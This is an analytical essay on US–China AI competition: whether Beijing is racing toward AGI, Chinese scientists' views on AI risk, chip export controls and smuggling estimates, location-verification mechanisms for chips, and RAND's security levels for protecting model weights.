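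On this reading, AI Plus is a plan for getting the whole economy to use AI. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney also describes it as guidance for adoption in every sector, continuing the 2017 strategy. But the plan does not exclude AGI. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) lists science and technology first among the six areas where the State Council wants AI to spread, and CSET's summary mentions research on various approaches to AI and a larger supply of data, computing power and skilled people. A country would want all of these whether it was trying to build AGI or only to sell better factory robots.

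The same questions give almost the opposite result for what Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. No one in China outranks Xi, and in Xinhua's official account he spoke of security risks and human control. The Chinese word for "security" was very probably *anquan*, in which case the phrase could equally mean "safety risks", and the mention of human control makes that the more natural reading. But Xi was talking to a foreign president, and he set no deadline or target and gave no ministry instructions. AI Plus has a lower-ranking author, but many further documents followed it. A specialist would want to see an instruction to a Chinese agency before treating Xi's remark as policy.

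### Whether Beijing wants AI in every factory or wants superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on the risks of advanced AI, thinks the AI race is largely an American invention. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he argues that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West and that the existing race to AGI is between companies mostly headquartered in the United States.

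Some people who tell the story gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using the threat of China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Their interest in the claim is a reason to ask for the Chinese evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

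Some of that evidence comes from Steve Hsu, who had predicted for years that Chinese science would overtake the West. Lovely reprints a comment by the writer Gwern on what Hsu reported in 2024 after meeting investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. Hsu found no interest in an arms race and no Chinese Manhattan Project. The people he met were confident that if the Americans invented something important, China could copy it a few years later and make most of the money. Hsu had no obvious motive to play down Chinese ambition, which makes his account more credible. But it is one man's impression, reported second-hand, and he formed it before DeepSeek's success in January 2025 changed how both countries saw Chinese AI.

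Beijing's support for open-source AI also fits badly with a secret dash for military dominance, since the Pentagon can download any open-weight model. It fits better with a plan for adoption, because free models spread faster. But a country that is behind can gain from openness even while it races, because publishing weights attracts users and undercuts the leader's prices. It would be much stronger evidence against a secret dash if a Chinese company took the lead and Beijing still let it publish everything.

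There is also a serious case that China's ambitions for AI extend to AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the final aim. *The three main doctrines* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment, about $140 billion, and a Reuters report that Beijing had told the country's AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing would have less reason to discourage such travel if it saw AI as just another industrial technology.

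These facts are compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's, because many of the people in this argument are answering different questions. Some Chinese companies say they want AGI, and there is no good reason to disbelieve them. The Chinese state pays for many of the things they would need. But nobody has produced good evidence for the separate claim that the state has decided to reach AGI before the Americans and is giving up other goals to do so. In *AI 2027*, Beijing starts to merge its companies' research into one project by the middle of 2026. In reality, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were still releasing rival open-weight models in 2026. A secret project could exist alongside them, but it would have to compete with them for a limited supply of chips.

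Even specialists reading the same text may take different points from it. The party's leaders met in July 2024 for a long-awaited session on the economy. The USCC picked out the slogan "new quality productive forces", which it interpreted as part of an effort to overtake the United States "across the full spectrum of national power". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, noticed the passage on AI safety in the party's document. Lovely quotes him calling it the "clearest indication we've seen" that such concerns had reached the top leadership. The leaders wanted both growth and oversight. How much weight each has is a matter of judgement, and years of reading such documents ought to improve that judgement.

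American policy would be no easier for a foreigner to interpret than China's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race, since it allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The title of the AI Action Plan includes the words "Winning the Race", and a Chinese analyst who had read only that title would not have predicted the chip exports.

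### What Chinese scientists' warnings show

Specialists also disagree about whether Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI. If they do, a joint limit is worth proposing, and if they don't, it may be a waste of time. Much of the public evidence consists of warnings by scientists. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, told a congressional hearing that his "suspicion is there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks. He was wrong, as anyone who had followed the Chinese discussion could have told him. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already described a significant change over the previous two years in how people in Chinese AI thought and talked about safety.

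Mahnken's remark comes from Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter post that is unusually careful about how to interpret such people. Well-known Chinese scientists avoid contradicting the party in public, and some occasionally repeat a message because officials told them to. But when the leadership has not settled on a view, experts have a lot of room to say what they think. Some may talk about safety mainly to look like members of a global class of far-sighted scientists, which the post says is likelier when their interest is recent and superficial. It also says the warnings are quite unlikely to be a trick to fool foreigners. Most of its sources are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that no one promoted in English.

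Logogram applies this to three scientists. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that could improve itself. In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first long Chinese papers on the risks of AGI. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, and later said that the right response to danger is to build better shields rather than blunt the spear. His interest is clearly old and sincere, but his academy's spending doesn't reflect it, and the academy has not produced much safety research.

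Zhou Bowen took up the subject later but has produced more work on it. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, and argues for what he calls the "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate. His laboratory runs one of the largest safety research groups in China. In one 100-page report, its researchers tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that their results were close to those of Western laboratories (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 422*). The report is better evidence of concern than speeches are, because the laboratory had to commit staff time to it. Logogram is less impressed by some of Zhou's other work, and finds that one project he presents as "safe by design" trains its model in much the usual way.

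Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, is the bluntest of the three. If machines become more intelligent than people, he says, "we will lose control over them". He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. He warns of catastrophe if AI develops *zhuguan yishi*. The literal translation, "subjective consciousness", might lead an English reader to dismiss the warning as philosophy of mind, but Logogram thinks he probably means an AI that has long-term goals, understands its own situation and can plan. Western researchers worry about this too.

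Lao Mein's *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong written from inside China, gives a less patient view. Beijing had just published draft rules for generative AI, and some Americans hoped this meant China might join a treaty. Lao Mein called the rules a public-relations statement that no one in China was discussing. According to the post, the only significant safety organisation was working on attracting people to the field, and the founder of the only technical alignment group was paying its costs himself. Lao Mein concluded that five years of effort had failed to produce a field, and that five more on the current path would fail too. One reader replied that the post contained almost no evidence, and another that China is a very big country with many kinds of people.

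Lao Mein's forecast did badly. Only about two years later, Zhou's laboratory was publishing large safety studies, and some of the country's leading AI thinkers had set up a national safety association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call this a pivotal moment in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Chinese AI safety research is still narrow. A reader of the Logogram post searched a database of scientific papers and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which more than a tenth of the papers were Chinese. Lao Mein knew from living in China that his colleagues thought AI risk sounded interesting and might work on it if someone paid them well, but he did not foresee that state-backed laboratories would soon be paying people to do it.

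He was closer to right about treaties. He argued that a government can regulate AI at home because it fears disorder, yet not want to limit AI by agreement, just as a country with safety rules for nuclear power stations may have no interest in giving up nuclear weapons. Beijing's actions since then fit this quite well. AI Plus includes plans for AI legislation and for better security assessments of AI services. In 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue with Washington and a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which limits what a Chinese company may build. When a limit did come up, Gao Wen put development first, but like Huang and Zhou he does not decide policy. It would be inconsistent to treat his remark as Beijing's refusal and their warnings as private opinions, or the other way round.

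Chinese officials have scientists near them who understand the danger and say so, but this doesn't show that the officials would give up any progress because of it. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the concern has reached the top leadership, and Gao's suggest which priorities it would compete with there.

### Which policies depend on whether China is racing

The case for a Manhattan Project depends heavily on whether China is racing. Such a project might keep the United States ahead if China is racing, but could start a race if it isn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Chinese readers would hear about the idea. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* traces how Chinese online media covered four Western essays on superintelligence,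 including *Situational Awareness*. Gwern asks what Washington would do with a one-year lead over a China that hadn't been racing if, after the United States announced it had reached AGI, Xi declared an emergency and started a crash programme.

Two scholars argue in Lawfare that racing ahead in AI often speeds up rivals, because they copy, distil and reverse-engineer the leader's work so quickly. If they are right, a costly American sprint makes sense only if China would have sprinted anyway.

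China's aims also affect how risky it would be for the United States to slow down. Amodei's waiting period would be dangerous if China were determined to overtake the United States. If China is mainly trying to get AI into its factories, the United States could probably accept the risk of waiting, and could even start before Beijing had agreed to anything. Chinese companies would still use the time to get closer, since some of them want AGI whatever the state wants, but ordinary commercial progress over a few months would be much less alarming than a national mobilisation.

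The implications for negotiations are less clear. Aschenbrenner would offer Beijing a deal only once the United States was plainly going to win, because he thinks that in a tight race neither side could resist cheating. If China has not started to race, now may be a better time for a deal, before it has a project to give up. But a government that doesn't expect AGI soon may see no reason to make concessions for a limit on it, and may suspect that the Americans want to freeze their lead. Evidence that Beijing isn't racing should make Washington less afraid, but it should not by itself make Washington much more confident that Beijing will accept a treaty.

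Other policies should stay the same. Companies should protect their weights whether or not China has a crash programme, because stealing a finished model is cheap and doesn't require a national commitment to AGI. Aschenbrenner himself worries about theft by North Korea and Iran. Researchers still need to learn how to control advanced AI, and governments still need to test it, because a system that escapes its developers' control is dangerous even if nobody else was trying to build one. American companies would also keep racing each other. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, their race is the one that most needs rules, and Congress could write those rules without understanding how China's government works.

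Aschenbrenner's prediction could still be right too, because it never assumed that China was already racing. China's leaders could change their minds in a few weeks, after a frightening American demonstration or a military crisis, and American laboratories could not become secure that quickly. It makes sense to do the slow security work in advance and to have people watching for the change. The signs would probably include an order moving chips from several companies to one, or a sudden end to the release of open weights. Some of these signs would appear in Chinese documents before anyone in Washington noticed them in the models.

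## Compute governance: where technical facts end and Chinese policy begins

Judging export controls on chips requires knowledge of China, even though having fewer chips limits what Chinese companies can do with AI, whatever Chinese leaders want. The controls lengthen the American lead only if several other things happen first, and Chinese officials can interfere with some of them.

### From a rule in Washington to a longer lead

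The rule starts with a performance threshold above which a chip needs a licence. Chipmakers design products to fall just under it, as Nvidia did with the H20 for Chinese buyers. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Whether a threshold works therefore depends on how much useful computing a buyer can get by connecting many weaker chips, which is an engineering question.

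Washington decides who gets a licence above the threshold, and its decisions are mostly a matter of American politics. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would require a licence above one threshold, forbid sales to countries of concern above a second, and let Congress block a licence. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill.

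The licences achieve little if chips reach China through other countries. Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them on (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has few resources to catch them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers probably made more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget from just three reported cases. Trade investigators know the most about smuggling, though finding out who owns a shell company may require someone who reads Chinese company records.

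Even if export controls were perfectly enforced, how many chips China ends up with would still depend heavily on Chinese industrial policy. Beijing decides how hard to push domestic production and whether to let in the American chips that Washington allows.

Fewer chips in China must then mean less training and deployment by Chinese companies, but these companies can also rent chips in other countries. American rules generally permitted this until November 2026. The new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as roughly 750 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the limit applies across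 linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's computing between buildings. Engineers can say whether 750 is the right number, but applying the limit depends on enforcement officers finding out who the customers really are.

The last link, from less computing to a longer lead, is technical again, and distillation has already weakened it.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

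CNAS (2023) expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Two years later, its researchers estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 and compares it with the CNAS estimate and one by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Because smugglers have moved to more powerful chips, Epoch also converts the numbers to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak computing power.

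| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Zakaria | To end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The medians are fairly close, but Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and half of Epoch's model follows the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

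Epoch estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first method starts with the chips that indictments and journalists describe as missing or diverted, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and smuggling that nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 a year. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

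Most of the uncertainty on the export side comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

The total from reported cases is also uncertain, because two cases account for almost nine-tenths of it. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia processors than Nvidia had counted at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If its processors were all found outside China, the reported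 total would fall by more than a third.

Customs data can do more to narrow the range than knowledge of Chinese politics, which would help little. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on journalists' sources or guesses about detection.

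These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be the larger channel. At the prices in the Supermicro case, Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $12 billion. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year. Some of that revenue must come from ordinary business in the five countries where the rule now requires licences, so the forecast is only roughly comparable with the $12 billion.

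### What Huawei can make, and how much China has

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output are close for 2025 but differ widely for 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. For 2026, a summary of SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) forecasts only about 300,000, unless smuggling or a Chinese memory maker filled the gap, while Epoch AI expects 1.5 million. A press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki put Huawei's plan at up to 1.6 million dies. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's main chips contain two, so that could mean only 800,000 chips.

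SemiAnalysis expected a fall because of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips, which Chinese factories could make only in small quantities. Epoch agrees that this is the bottleneck. It estimates that new Chinese production and newly smuggled supplies of such memory will be enough for only about 320,000 chips in 2026, close to the SemiAnalysis total. Another 430,000 will use memory that was stockpiled or smuggled earlier. The remaining 750,000 will be a new model that Huawei appears to have designed to use slower memory, which Chinese factories can make in bulk. If Epoch is right, SemiAnalysis understood the shortage well but did not foresee how Huawei would get around it, though a specialist in the Chinese memory industry might have.

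The fivefold disagreement matters less than it seems, because even Huawei's best chip has only about half the computing power of an H100. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while it expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range, Huawei's output would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch concluded in October 2026 that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch estimate of 15% for China's share. The 80,000 Hours figure, that China has a sixteenth of America's supply, would put its share below 5%. Tao also gives an official Chinese total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. Federal Reserve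 staff (2026) count only verified Chinese systems and treat the result as a lower bound because China publishes so little.

Uncertainty about smuggling accounts for much of this spread. On Epoch's figures, China's share at the end of 2025 would be about 7% if smuggling was at the bottom of the range and about 13% if it was at the top. Researchers who read Chinese could narrow the rest of the spread by checking tenders and local approvals for data centres. But China's total is far below America's on any plausible estimate, and Huawei's output in 2026 is too small to change that.

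### The chips Beijing would not let in

Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, but this is weak evidence that China refused the chip, because the American restriction covered most of the quarter.

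In December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the H200, roughly six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. He wrote that Xi had "responded positively", as Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025) reports. Meanwhile China's planning commission and industry ministry were asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and why. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials were considering limiting each company's imports based on how many Chinese chips it bought. Two weeks after Trump's announcement, Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Beijing had not yet approved any purchases.

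The Commerce Department's rule followed in January 2026. Among other conditions, it capped shipments to China at half of what American customers received, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The officials who set that cap presumably expected a lot of demand. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, said that H200 exports had been minimal. The same month, The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training models, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

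Two people told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the three months to late October. If those sales had included the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost at most $4,000, far below any realistic price. So either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, or the reported stockpile figure is too high.

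On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before that.

Chinese companies wanted H200 chips, but their government was holding them back because it did not want to depend on American technology. CNA reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the Chinese grey market, around three times the price a year earlier.

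The Institute for Progress (IFP) came close to predicting this. In arguing against sales of the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip, it wrote that Beijing would probably create artificial demand for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. But that restriction would cover only one part of the economy, and IFP did not say that ministries would hold up purchases by China's largest internet companies. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), warned that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The calculation may well be right, but it assumes Beijing would let the chips in.

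People didn't need years of study to doubt that it would, because Beijing had restricted the H20 a few months earlier and Reuters reported the ministries' hesitation within two weeks of Trump's announcement. The mistake was treating Xi's reported reaction as China's decision.

The mistake mattered. An H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H100, so the H200s reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong have nearly as much total computing power as all the smuggled chips in Epoch's median estimate. Two Chinese agencies could add that much to the country's supply by changing their minds.

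### A tracker that Beijing calls a back door

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to make smuggling easier to catch. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or an on-chip mechanism that reports a chip's location.

In the best-known mechanism, a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times its reply, which contains a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, such a reply rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

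The technical objections have weakened. The American chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet them. Infobae reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. It also reports that CSET concluded a signal from the chip is the cheapest option.

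Congress has been cautious about what to require. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March did not make companies install tracking or remote shut-off technology, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. None of the three bills was law yet. That week Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors'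 locations.

Beijing objected long before any of this was compulsory. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did. The bill, then two months old, had already given Chinese officials a security argument against buying the H20.

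Their rejection does not matter much if the purpose is to catch smugglers. The chips that need checking are supposed to be in Malaysia or Singapore, and their owners don't need Beijing's permission to answer a signal. If a smuggler in Shenzhen disconnects a chip, it stops answering, and investigators know which exporter to visit. The mechanism could still fail if, for instance, owners found a way to copy the chip's identity or data centres in other countries refused to cooperate.

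Rejection matters a great deal if Washington wants to sell chips to China and keep some control over how buyers use them. A mechanism that works perfectly in the laboratory is useless for this purpose if the chips go unsold. Rejection would also make the mechanism useless if both governments meant to use chips to check compliance with a treaty.

A China specialist could also help judge how seriously to take the objection. Security officers anywhere would worry about a foreign processor that reports its location to a foreign company, and Americans would not accept a Chinese one. But Beijing also had an industrial reason to discourage H20 purchases, which was to protect Huawei. Its later behaviour suggests that this reason was at least as important. It let large companies import thousands of H200s for training, which is some of their most valuable work. That would be strange if officials were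 convinced that Nvidia's chips were being used to spy on them. If officials mainly want to protect Huawei, a promise to leave out trackers would sell very few extra chips.

### Whether controls slow China or speed up its substitution

The case that controls work rests mostly on supply. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei's chips are likely to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. American restrictions keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese versions before 2030. Manufacturing is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months to make at China's main chip foundry, compared with roughly three for a similar process in Taiwan.

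Chinese developers have also preferred American chips when they could get them. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes much of this to buggy, poorly documented software.

The opposing argument is that export controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei. Few companies would put up with Huawei's software while they could buy Nvidia's best products, but once they couldn't, Huawei gained customers, revenue and people to report its bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese manufacturers delivered 1.65 million AI processors as the government pushed data centres to use them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular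 models and beginning to train new ones. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia's lobbying for H200 sales, argued that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese firms have already largely overcome the restrictions.

The executive's claim is hard to reconcile with the production figures, and he has a financial interest in making it. Apart from that claim, both cases can be true. Huawei can take over most of the Chinese market while that market has far less computing power than it would have had under free trade. The more important disagreement is about the 2030s. By then, export controls might have forced Chinese industry to develop to the point where it no longer needs anything Washington could withhold.

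The H200 episode is evidence against the version of the substitution argument in which American restrictions drive China towards its own chips. On that view, relaxing the restrictions should have slowed the move, but when Washington relaxed them, Beijing used its own import approvals to protect domestic chipmakers. Selling chips to a country is a poor way to keep it dependent if its government is determined to avoid dependence.

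The offer may have come too late. After three years of controls and a roughly three-month ban on the H20, Chinese officials had good reason to think that Americans might cut off any supply at short notice. Without that experience, they might have let companies go on buying Nvidia's chips for another decade. But the "Made in China 2025" plan predates the controls by seven years. Judging how much the controls added to an existing ambition requires detailed knowledge of Chinese industrial policy, which chip counts can't replace.

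The objection that export controls create customers for Chinese suppliers applies less to chipmaking equipment than to chips. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, and a ban on equipment does the same for Chinese toolmakers, but the equipment ban also limits how many chips Huawei can sell in the meantime. One could therefore think that Washington should allow more chip sales to China and fewer equipment sales.

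### Which proposals hold whatever China wants

Better enforcement of export controls is useful whether China is racing to AGI or equipping factories, because a government that has controls needs to know how many chips are leaking in either case. An official who wants looser controls needs the same number to judge what the current ones achieve. CNAS supported raising the enforcement bureau's budget from $191 million to $313 million, and proposed rewards for whistleblowers and location checks on chips outside China. None of these measures requires a forecast of Beijing's behaviour, and location data would narrow the smuggling estimates more than further modelling would.

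Refusing to sell China advanced chips is also a fairly robust policy for anyone who wants to limit Chinese computing power. It keeps out chips that Beijing would have let in, and gives up little if Beijing would have turned them away. Beijing actually took a rather shrewd middle course, accepting some H200s for training and reserving most other work for Chinese processors. Washington also has more reason to direct each chip to its most valuable use because, as CNAS (2026) points out, chip production now limits how fast anyone can add computing power. A strategist who thinks China isn't racing will see less benefit in refusing sales, and might trade the restriction for something else.

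Selling chips to keep China dependent fails if Beijing limits purchases, and so does any plan that relies on the 25% payment.

The limits on equipment and on rented computing are harder to classify. The Match Act would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Beijing is already trying to replace foreign suppliers about as fast as it can, so a stricter rule may not change its aims much, but it could change how Beijing retaliates. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures in November, and an engineer cannot estimate their cost. Technical facts can show which direction these policies should take, but deciding how far to push them requires a judgement about China.

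To govern chips in China, Foster's next proposal would depend on Chinese policy more than any of the others. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring advanced processors to verify an operating licence before going online. This would let Washington stop a diverted chip from working, while the Chip Security Act would only locate it. The requirement might suit data centres in friendly countries. In China, companies would have to build their most important systems on processors that American officials could disable. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 merely on suspicion of such a feature.

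## Theft, sabotage and military advantage: what security knowledge adds

Keeping chips out of China does little to preserve the American lead if Chinese developers can copy American companies' models. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the leading laboratory can protect its work, and that the first country to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Some people who think racing is futile assume that rivals would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. These assumptions are partly about espionage and military capabilities, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

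### What it would take to protect a model

A spy who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of defence work, describes what a laboratory would have to do to prevent such theft. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and eight senior security staff at leading AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and ability, and for each class defined a security level (SL) that would probably stop those attackers.

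| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers with no particular target | Access logs, a second login step |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, two independent layers of defence |
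| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the attacking government gives the operation. RAND thought the most capable states could carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. So a laboratory can't tell which level it needs without estimating how badly Beijing wants its models, and someone who knows China's intelligence services could help with that estimate.

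In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from the national-security agencies to get there. Part of the difficulty is technical. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so one defence is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding them. At one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, giving the security team time to notice. But a company with millions of customers has to send out a lot of data, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits would work and whether customers would accept them.

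Security also depends on how the company is organised. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. At SL4, the company also vets its investors and gives its security staff the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want. Engineers can't make these changes themselves, and a company in a race has a strong reason to delay them.

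A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose strict security slows a laboratory's research by a fifth, so it loses 2.4 months of progress over a year. If the laboratory is six months ahead and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worth having only if it lowers the chance of a theft that year by more than 40 percentage points. A chief executive who thinks theft is unlikely will decide against the security. The calculation ignores the harm thieves could do to everyone else with the model, so governments have a reason not to leave the decision to her.

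Experience of intelligence work matters most when she estimates that chance. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so anyone who relies on published cases will underestimate the danger. The experts mostly agreed about what would stop ordinary criminals, but their opinions about the most capable states ranged from thinking SL3 measures would be enough to thinking no system could seriously hinder them.

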